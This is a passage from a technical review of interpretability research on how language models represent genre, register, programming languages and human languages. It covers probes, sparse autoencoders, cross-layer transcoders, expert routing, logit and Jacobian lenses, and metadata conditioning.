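Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes to identify genre from the activations of Mistral-7B. They used two sets of text. They generated the first by giving the instruction-tuned version of the model 669 prompts, such as a request for a tale about a machine that predicts the future. GPT-4 Turbo split the results into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed mislabelled chunks. The second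 set was about 23,000 English web texts from the Corpus of Online Registers of English. The researchers merged the corpus's detailed categories into eight: news report, informational text, opinion, sports report, personal blog, persuasion, discussion and instructions.

They ran each text through Mistral-7B, averaged the activations at each layer, and trained a range of simple classifiers on 80% of the texts. They tested the classifiers on the rest and scored them by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so the 214 web texts with instructions count as much as the 6,992 news reports. Random guesses in proportion to each category's frequency would score about 0.20 with five categories and 0.125 with eight. The best classifiers reached 0.98 on the model-written text and 0.71 on the web text, and classifiers generally did better on deeper layers.

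The lower score better indicates how well a probe can identify genre in ordinary text. Eight categories are harder to tell apart than five, and opinion, persuasion and personal blogs resemble each other more than code resembles a story. Model-written text is also unusually uniform. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, had Llama and Mistral models continue Wikipedia articles and news reports from their openings, and answer forum questions from the title alone. On almost every measure of syntax, the models' sentences varied less than the human originals. If generated stories are all alike, they are easier to separate from generated instructions than real stories are from real instructions. The first set also has about six chunks per prompt, so a random split would put paragraphs of one story in both the training and the test data, and a probe could then recognise a narrative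 by its hero's name.

As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, and these probes scored lower on both sets. A random model still gives each token its own fixed vector, so its averaged activations roughly record which tokens a text contains. The trained model must therefore add something that helps to separate the categories. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes detect true representations of genre, but the added information could also be about topic. For example, a trained model represents "goalkeeper" and "striker" as related, so a probe on it can identify a sports report from words that never appeared in the probe's training examples. The random model has not learned these relations, so its probe would score lower even if the probes detected only sport.

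A trained model may also represent layout, such as the brackets and indentation of code, more clearly than a random one, so a probe could identify code from layout alone. A stricter test would train the probes on news reports and blogs about politics, for instance, and test them on news reports and blogs about food. When Roussinov and colleagues separated topics in this way, GPT-4o classified genres much less accurately, and the probes might too.

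### Slang in three languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, controlled vocabulary more tightly. They studied informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, using words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". They collected 8,621 uses of 130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian words. Because the word is the same in both senses, a feature can separate the senses only by responding to context.

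The researchers took the activations at the word itself and encoded them with sparse autoencoders of 131,072 features. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on slang:

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

One feature in layer 20 was active on 60% of English slang tokens and 8% of literal ones, so its score for English is 0.52. Kialy and colleagues found nine features in layer 9 and ten in layer 20 that ranked in the top 100 for all three languages. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average number of shared features was 0.74 and the highest was 7, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. But most of the top-ranked features, about 210 in each layer, made the top 100 for only one language. No single feature detects slang reliably. Of the tokens that activated the most precise feature they highlight, 97% were slang, but it was active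 on only 24% of all slang tokens.

To steer the model, they averaged the output directions of the ten shared features in layer 20, scaled the result to length one, and added it to the residual stream with a strength between −150 and 100. The model then continued 20 openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages. Six of these languages, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, were not used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each continuation from 0 to 1.

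Formality fell in all nine languages as the strength of the shared features increased, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. Across the six new languages, the average rating dropped from 0.55 to 0.25. Random features had no such effect. In a separate English test with strengths from −150 to 150, the shared features lowered formality from 0.62 to 0.17, while random features left it at about 0.43. The model also used each language's own slang, such as the Russian word for "bomb" to praise a film. About 10% of continuations switched language, mostly to English. The formality ratings correlated with a human's at 0.80 in German but only 0.37 in Russian, so they are more trustworthy in some languages than in others.

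Even when the same word appears in both senses, the two uses can differ in topic, emotion and attitude, as Kialy and colleagues acknowledge. They doubt that anyone can fully separate register from meaning. Much of the slang in this data expresses praise or strong emotion. Two of the shared features raise the scores of "coolest" and "awesome" as well as "dudes" and "vibes", and many of the test openings call for an opinion, such as on a film or a shop's coffee. The features could therefore partly represent enthusiasm, which tends to sound informal. Steering the model while it writes a casual but unexcited message, such as a note about who is buying milk, would help to separate informality from enthusiasm.

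These experiments show that adding the direction can make the model's writing less formal, but they also leave open whether the model uses the features when it reads. If it relies on them to predict informal text, removing them should raise its loss much more on a chat between friends than on a formal version of the same chat.

### Writing habits in generated books

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) edited features related to style and measured the effect on the next token. Their paper, *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, comes from the company Pageshift Entertainment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books and fitted a sparse autoencoder with 82,944 features to its activations. A language model proposed 1,632 labels for recurring patterns in generated samples and marked the passages that showed each pattern. The researchers looked for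 features active on those passages, renamed them after inspecting where they were active, and tested them on pairs of possible next words.

For a feature that seems to build up conflict, one such pair is "conflict" and "peace". The support score is the drop in the first word's lead when the researchers remove the feature:

support = [score(conflict) − score(peace)] with the feature − [score(conflict) − score(peace)] without it

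A score of 1.42, the average for this pair, means that removing the feature typically divides the odds of "conflict" over "peace" by about four. Zierstek and colleagues kept six findings, one of them a group of related features:

| What the feature seems to do | Cases tested | Cases with a positive score | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes of a conflict | 24 | 79% | 0.847 |
| Introduce an immediate threat | 24 | 83% | 0.527 |
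| Set up a search for a hidden truth | 32 | 62% | 0.142 |
| Make survival costly | 64 | 61% | 0.138 |
| Introduce a secret or uncanny clue | 32 | 44% | 0.018 |
| Explain how a story develops (group) | 216 | 53% | 0.016 |

The first two clearly affect the words tested. The last two are close to the 50% expected by chance, even though the researchers had already discarded candidates that failed their tests.

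The word pairs also measure content more than style. A feature that favours "danger" over "comfort" may just represent the concept of danger. A test of style should use two words that mean nearly the same thing, like "begin" and "commence", so that a change in their odds reflects style rather than content.

### Programming languages

Programming languages avoid part of this problem because the same program can be written in several of them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* had two Llama-based models translate code between 21 pairs of languages. Applying the logit lens to the intermediate layers produced mostly English words and programming keywords, and English tokens had high probabilities in the second half of those layers. Languages with many keywords were closest to this shared representation, whichever two languages the model was translating between.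 Many keywords, such as "return" and "while", are also English words, so it is hard to tell how much the models convert code into English and how much code and English just share a vocabulary.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons that are active on a programming language and also affect the model's loss. Its score combines a neuron's activation with the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in that activation would change the loss. The researchers confirmed by ablation that some neurons specialise in one language, and found others that matter for code in general. Related programming languages had similar neurons. Probes for syntax and meaning suggested that the middle layers represent what a program does largely independently of its language. This resembles the pattern Tang and colleagues found for human languages in Llama 2, where the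 language-selective neurons were mostly in the first and last layers.

Researchers have also tried to steer the choice of programming language. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) computes a direction, the difference between average activations for a target language and for a contrasting set, and adds it at every token of the prompt. The paper measures how often the model then writes in the target language, both when the prompt names no language and when it asks for a different one. Like the slang experiment, this tests control over what the model writes, not whether the model uses the direction to recognise code it reads.

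Code is probably the easiest genre to distinguish from prose, since brackets and indentation identify it. Comments would make a harder test. "Check that the list is not empty" could be a comment in a Go file or a line in an email to a colleague. If the activations on that sentence differ between the two settings, the model is carrying the genre over from the surrounding text, much as Martins and Dunn found with sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese.

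### What a source label is worth

If recognising the source of a text helps a model predict it, telling the model the source might help too. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each training document and trained the model to predict only the document. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also learn to work without them.

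A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together. The full benefit also required fairly small groups, since keeping only endings such as "org" lowered the average to 56.2%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference of half a point could be partly due to chance.

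The models clearly used the addresses. A model trained with an address on every document throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without addresses. A model trained with the usual final phase answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before them, compared with 53.6% for the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. So a stated source can affect how a model continues a text. Gao and colleagues did not look inside their models, so it is unknown whether the models use the same internal signal when they must infer the source from the text.

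Labels for genre itself have done less well. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Some of the models saw two labels before each document, one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, a category close to genre. These labels did not speed up training, but they were effective for steering what the models wrote. Full web addresses did speed up training, but the gain appeared only on tests whose prompts included five worked examples. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method in their own setup.

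A coarse label can't lower the loss much, for a mathematical reason. For an ideal predictor, the total saving over a document is the information that the text x shares with the label s:

total saving = Σₜ [H(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − H(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, s)] = I(x; s) ≤ H(s)

H is the entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits, and I is the shared information. With 24 topics and 24 formats there are 576 labels, so H(s) is at most log₂ 576, or about 9.2 bits. Spread over a document of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.01 bits per token. A label saves little because the model can soon infer the topic and format from the text. Recognising the genre may improve prediction far more, since a model that never did so would predict worse throughout the document.

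More detailed labels can be more useful. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote free-form descriptions of each document's topic and format. Models trained with these descriptions on 80 billion tokens outperformed models trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Full web addresses also lowered the training loss, but partly because they reveal content. An address ending in "wiki/Metadata" contains a word that is sure to appear on the page, so the model can copy it. The drop in loss therefore doesn't measure how much knowing the genre helps.

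To test whether models represent writing style, the same study trained probes to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. Probes on the later layers identified every author correctly. But each journalist tends to write about the same subjects, so these probes too could be relying on topic rather than style. Models trained with any of the labels tested did better than the ordinary model on author, topic and document quality.

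Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found the opposite for short texts. They generated sequences from 32 artificial grammars, made by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. They trained some models with labels for these choices before half of the sequences, and others without labels. Both kinds had about the same loss on new, unlabelled sequences. But after only five tokens, linear probes could barely identify the grammar in models trained with detailed labels, and did clearly better in models trained without labels. Given five tokens to continue, the model trained without labels completed 81% of sequences grammatically, and the one trained with labels for all five levels completed none. With 25 tokens, the figures were 82% and 83%.

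The two studies may not conflict. The *Guardian* probes read the activations at the 100th token, and in the artificial grammars most of the difference had disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. The early gap makes sense because a label in front of the text removes much of the benefit of identifying the source from a few tokens.

### Testing whether a model uses genre

A convincing test of a genre representation would keep the topic fixed and show that intervening on the representation changes the model's predictions in a way specific to the genre, with little effect on anything else. Gurnee and colleagues came close when they ablated neurons for patents and other kinds of document, because the loss rose mainly on documents of the corresponding kind. But they did not control for topic, so the patent neuron may partly detect text about machinery.

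To separate the two, researchers could collect patents and news reports about the same inventions in two fields, such as engines and drugs. They would remove headings and numbering, which give patents away, and compute a direction from the engine texts only:

d = (mean activation on engine patents) − (mean activation on engine news)

They would then run the model on drug patents and set the component along d to its average value on drug news. If d represents genre, the loss on drug patents should rise, especially at words such as "comprising" and "wherein". If d mostly reflects something about engines, that loss should change little. The loss on unrelated text, such as recipes, should barely change, and edits of the same size in random directions should affect the loss on the patents much less.

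The choice of direction matters too, because a difference in averages, like a probe, can pick out something the model does not use. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the model's own output step, instead of a trained probe, to decide how to change the activations. For patents, researchers could find the change that most favours "comprising" over "including", then check whether it also affects other words typical of patents. A change that affects only that pair reflects a word preference rather than a representation of genre.

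## From input language to output language

To answer a question in French, a model has to work out the answer and put it into French. Researchers have traced how a model does this, from the features that detect the language to the word it produces, but nobody has yet done the same for genre. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the most detailed trace, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

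### Tracing features through the model

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one place in a model, but not how they affect each other. Lindsey and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate all the model's feed-forward layers using features that are mostly zero. Theirs had 30 million features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

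imitated output of layer k = Σⱼ W(j→k) z(j) + b(k), for all j ≤ k

Here z(j) is the list of feature strengths at layer j, W(j→k) holds the vectors that those features add at layer k, and b(k) is a constant. A feature can write directly to distant layers, so a signal such as "French" does not need a new feature in each layer. This keeps the resulting diagrams fairly simple.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever it missed as a fixed correction. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had when the real model read the prompt. A feature's effect on a later feature's input is then the earlier feature's activation times a constant. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the input tokens to the predicted word. Lindsey and colleagues removed the weak arrows and grouped similar features by hand.

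The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers checked its predictions by changing activations in the real model. They obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the example below.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The missing word was the opposite of "small", and the sentence ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be "large" in the language of the sentence.

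The model's computation is similar in all three languages. At the word for "small", early features represent small size. At the final position, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite. Together, these activate features for "large" that work in many languages. Also at the final position, features in the first few layers track the language. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and others to the beginning of a French document. These French features activate late features that raise the score of the French word for "large".

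In the French trace, the word "contraire" (opposite) takes up several tokens. The model combines these in its early layers, before the shared features for "opposite" become active.

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 contributed enough to the answer to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker parts. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but matter much more in one of them.

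### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

If the model handles "opposite", "small" and the language separately, researchers should be able to change each without affecting the other two. Lindsey and colleagues changed "opposite" to "synonym" by suppressing the antonym features and activating synonym features from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the sentence, including French and Chinese. The features for "large" weakened, while features earlier in the computation did not change.

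This swap needed unnaturally strong activations. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength in the English synonym prompt, and the edit began to work only at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which supports the idea that the model uses a shared mechanism for them. But the need for such strong activations suggests that the edited features are only part of what makes the model give an opposite. Other features that the researchers did not edit, or that the transcoder failed to capture, may have continued to push the model toward an opposite.

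To change the word whose opposite the model gave, the researchers replaced the features for small size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt about "hot". The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. To change the language, they replaced the early features that track it with those for another language. The model then gave the opposite of "small" in the new language, although the prompt had not changed.

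These swaps are stronger evidence than the graph because they change the real model's output. They show that features from an English prompt can control the meaning of a French or Chinese answer. But in each sentence the input and output languages were the same, so the language swap cannot show whether the edited features represent the language of the text so far or the language of the next word. A translation prompt would distinguish these two possibilities.

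The antonym features seem to work partly by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to. The trace also cannot show how this happens, because the method fixes the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a way to add this step to attribution graphs. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of a vector from the current position and one from the earlier position. If both vectors are sums of features, the dot product splits into a contribution from each pair of features, such as "opposite" at the end of the sentence and "small size" earlier on.

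### How much the languages share

The result for one antonym could be a special case, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features translations share. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they listed the features active anywhere in a paragraph and computed the Jaccard overlap with the list for its translation. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active on almost any text.

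Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages in Latin script. Anthropic says in a summary for general readers that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. Karne also found more sharing in larger models when comparing Serbian scripts.

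The measurement ignores how strongly a feature is active and whether it affects the answer. Each model also needs its own transcoder, and a transcoder with a larger dictionary might split a shared feature into separate features for each language. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from the transcoders.

The results fit a three-stage account like the one Tang and colleagues proposed for Llama 2, in which early layers convert tokens into shared features, middle layers work mainly with these features, and late layers select the output words. But the language signal persists in the middle layers, where Martins and Dunn could still tell Spanish sentences from Portuguese ones. Without such a signal, the late layers would have to detect the language again.

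### Models trained with different amounts of English

Claude's training data is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the shared features depend on one language dominating that data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training data, and the other four languages split the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model on simple stories. All the models shared a tokeniser built from equal amounts of each language, so differences between them should come from the training mixture.

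They then trained cross-layer transcoders and scored each feature much as LAPE does, but counted 16-token sequences instead of single tokens. They also divided the entropy by ln 5, so a feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one equally active in only French and German scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

For every mixture, the average score in the 12-layer models was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. A model trained on equal amounts of the four other languages, with no English, showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore form without English.

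Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the pattern is a property of the architecture, which goes further than their evidence. The 4-layer models did not show the pattern, and every model was trained on at least four languages, so the pattern might depend on depth and multilingual training data as much as on the transformer design.

They also studied what determines the models' output language. In each language, a small number of late features are active on 50% to 100% of tokens, much like the context neurons in Pythia. The tokens where these features are inactive are mostly at the beginning of a sequence, when the language is still uncertain, especially between French, English and German. The attribution graphs show that the late features get the language directly from early features and the input tokens' vectors, so the middle layers do not have to recompute it.

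To test this, the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and activated those for another, using values from a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making the correct word the top prediction usually required changing more features or trying different strengths. So the late features affect the output language but do not control it alone.

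The early quotation-mark features that Lindsey and colleagues edited also appeared in these models, but only in some contexts. They may therefore matter a lot in the antonym prompts, which all end with a quotation mark, and much less in ordinary text.

A further experiment suggests where the models have difficulty with languages other than English. Harrasse and colleagues trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared the features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that had changed a lot raised the scores of words in the target language. Arabic also caused difficulties early on, because the tokeniser often split its words into small fragments. The layers up to layer 3 used much of their computation to put the fragments back together.

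These models are tiny by current standards, and the transcoders only approximate their computations. The scores rose and fell similarly in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model is still small.

### Experts for different languages

Many large models have a built-in record of which parts they use for each language. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer is replaced by many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

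output = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ(x), over the selected experts

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and αᵢ is the weight the router assigns to that expert. Researchers can record the router's choices without training a sparse autoencoder or a probe.

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran translations of the same sentences through four such models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's weights over the tokens and compared the result with the average for the English version. They used a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, adjusted for how concentrated the weights were:

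JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the average expert weights for the two languages. Without the adjustment, the divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if the languages have no experts in common. If two experts receive 75% and 25% of the weight for French, and 25% and 75% for English, the divergence is about 0.19.

The routing of non-English text differed most from that of English text in the first and last layers and least in the middle, as with Claude's features. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In the last layers, the models also sent most tokens of a non-English language to the same few experts. For languages that a model handled very poorly, such as Bambara, the routing stayed different from English routing throughout.

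The researchers also compared medical and mathematical English with general English. They found the reverse pattern, though weaker, with the largest differences in the middle layers. This suggests that a model may process the subject of a text in different layers from its language. The comparison is weaker evidence about genre, because the texts differed in topic as well as form.

Models tended to score higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. To test whether the routing affects performance, Bandarkar and colleagues identified the middle-layer experts that the models used most for mathematics in English and made the router favour them in other languages. Average accuracy on non-English mathematics questions rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, and by 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points in two other models. English accuracy fell slightly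 in all three, so the change did not improve mathematics in general. But the gains were small and required different settings for each model, and intervening in slightly different layers made the results worse.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the stages more directly in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They identified experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router used mainly for one language and prevented it from selecting them. They did this separately in the early, middle and late layers, then gave the model mathematics questions in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, as "consistency", how reliably the model answered in the language of the question:

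| Language | Accuracy: normal | Early experts blocked | Late experts blocked | Consistency: normal | Early experts blocked | Late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 3.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 12.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 85.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |

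With its late-layer French experts blocked, the model almost never answered consistently in French, yet it solved slightly more of the problems. This is strong evidence that the model can work out an answer even when it can't express it in the right language. The loss of French was specific to blocking these experts, since blocking those of other languages had little effect on French.

Blocking the early experts badly reduced accuracy in Bengali and Swahili, where the model often misread the problems, but had little effect in French and German. The separation was also less clear for Swahili, where blocking the late experts reduced accuracy far more than consistency.

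Blocking experts in the middle layers had little effect in most languages. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that these layers are independent of language, but they also found far fewer language-specific experts there. Blocking fewer experts would probably do less damage in any layer, so blocking the same number at each depth would be a fairer test. The router also replaces a blocked expert with another one, so the experiment measures how well the substitute performs.

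### Do models "think in English"?

The idea that models translate everything into English internally owes much to a 2024 study of Llama 2, whose training data was almost 90% English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth to translate. They applied the logit lens at each layer and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent. They chose words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read both probabilities directly.

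For "fleur", the intermediate layers favoured "flower" before the last layers switched to the Chinese word. In the largest model, with 80 layers, neither language was likely in the first 40 layers. English was then more likely until about layer 70, and Chinese was more likely in the last ten. A fill-in-the-blank task gave a similar result. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English.

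Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that the model translates into English. They measured how much of the activation vector x points towards the vocabulary's output vectors, the vectors that the model uses to score tokens:

energy² = (average of cos² between x and the output vectors) / (average of cos² between pairs of output vectors)

This energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of what the middle layers represent therefore has little direct effect on the token scores, and the logit lens cannot show it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that are closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

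Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write whole sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French nouns, but the English equivalents of grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear. In Mandarin, English equivalents appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, a mainly English model, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages.

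They also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. This is evidence that English has an advantage, but the advantage has more than one possible explanation. A model trained mainly on English may represent topics more clearly in English text, which would make the English vectors less noisy. The vectors must also act on something that the languages share, because otherwise English vectors would not work at all when the output is in French.

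Lindsey and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They conclude that the shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are truly multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" affect the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on late features that select words in those languages. English quotation marks work partly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word.

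A hypothetical example shows how such a model could appear to think in English. Suppose a shared feature for large size adds 3 to the score of "large" and 2 to the score of the French word "grand". If nothing else affects the two words, the logit lens would show "large" as about 2.7 times as likely as "grand". If a late French feature then adds 4 to the score of "grand", that word becomes about 20 times as likely as "large". The lens would show English followed by French, even though the model never used the English word as a step in its computation.

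Harrasse and colleagues also describe English as a default, because their models had fewer features for dominant languages in late layers. Counting features is weaker evidence than tracing their effects, since a search can miss English features, just as LAPE missed English neurons.

The choice of method also affects how English the middle layers appear. Bayazit and colleagues compared several methods on fully trained models. The raw logit lens gave the most weight to English. A "tuned lens", which is trained to convert each layer's activations into the form used by the last layer, favoured the languages of the task, as did the method that compares activations with clusters for each language.

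Each of these methods has its own bias. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may show the French word that comes later instead of an English intermediate step. The clusters come from text in each language, so they may reflect the language of the input even while the model is computing an English word. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known correct answer to check the methods against.

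The results also depend on the model. In translations between languages other than English, Llama 2 often kept a high probability on English words, while the more multilingual Apertus did so much less. With the cluster method, the activations in Apertus sometimes resembled those for a language that was neither English nor the language of the prompt. Instruction tuning made little difference to how English the models appeared.

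Similarity to English is also ambiguous. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that activations in R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, are closer to those for English in languages with plenty of training data. The paper interprets this as movement towards English-centred reasoning. But these languages would also move closer to English if they and English all moved towards a common representation. Comparing French directly with Spanish or Japanese would help to show whether English is at the centre.

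Word translation gives some evidence for a common middle stage. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) found that the correct answer often appeared in an intermediate layer in a language other than the target, and that the mix of intermediate languages depended little on the target. It attributes many failures to the last step, where the model has the right meaning but does not produce the right word. This agrees with the results of blocking French experts in Qwen3, though the evidence again relies on decoding the intermediate layers.

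To test whether a model needs the English word, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the model answers less accurately. In the French antonym prompt, they could subtract the output vector of "grand" from that of "large" and remove the resulting direction from the middle layers. This would eliminate the lead of "large" over "grand" in the logit lens while leaving most of the activations unchanged. If the model still answered "grand" as reliably as before, the English word would probably be a by-product. If it failed much more often than after edits of the same size in random directions, English would look more like a necessary step.

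## Naming a language and writing in it

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 relies on something different when it names the language of a text, such as a Spanish story, than when it continues the text in that language. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), mainly compares language models with a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but readers can judge its language experiment without that theory.

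### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the layers between the one it reads and the output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what those layers do on average. A small change to the residual stream at one position alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. The relation is roughly linear for small changes, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers computed this matrix for each layer ℓ on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and took the average:

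J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The matrix W turns final vectors into token scores, and each row of W J(ℓ) is a direction for one vocabulary token. Moving the activations along the "Spanish" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write the word "Spanish" now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to a single text.

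The researchers read a layer by listing the tokens whose directions best match its activations. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model and show the next token in the last few layers, so most experiments use the layers in between.

The lens can also exchange one concept for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the "Spanish" and "French" directions, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which allows for overlap between the two. Then

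c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c holds the activation's two coordinates and c′ holds them in reverse order. An activation with 6 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French" ends up with 1 of "Spanish" and 6 of "French". Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same, including any information about Spanish that the model stores elsewhere.

### Exchanging "Spanish" for "French"

The researchers used eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. They gave the model several tasks for each one and made the swap across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

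| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

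Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on nearly every trial and had little effect on the last two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so it was available to swap even when the model was only continuing the text. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, concludes that the model continues text automatically. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, describes two routes for using the same fact.

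The change from "Spanish" to "French" partly follows from the method, since the researchers defined the "French" direction by its tendency to make the model write "French". The change of author to "Hugo" is more informative, because the model has to use the swapped-in language to look up an author.

Another experiment tested whether directions outside the lens could control such answers equally well. The model was asked to think of an item from one of 14 categories, including languages, and name it. The researchers computed a direction for each item without using the lens, then split it into a part built from J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. Swapping that part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. Naming an item therefore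 seems to depend on a small part of what the model represents about it.

### The untouched passage

The language swap changed the question but not the passage. When the model writes its next Spanish word, it can still use attention to draw evidence from the passage, and soon also from the Spanish words it has just written. Continuation might therefore use the same "Spanish" direction as naming, but read it from the passage. The inserted sentence raises the same problem, because the model could detect the change of language while reading the passage and only retrieve the result at the question.

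The experiment shows that naming depends on the "Spanish" direction at the question tokens, while continuation can proceed without it there. But the experiment is small, and if each passage counts as one trial, eight unchanged continuations are compatible with a true rate as high as about 30% of continuations changing.

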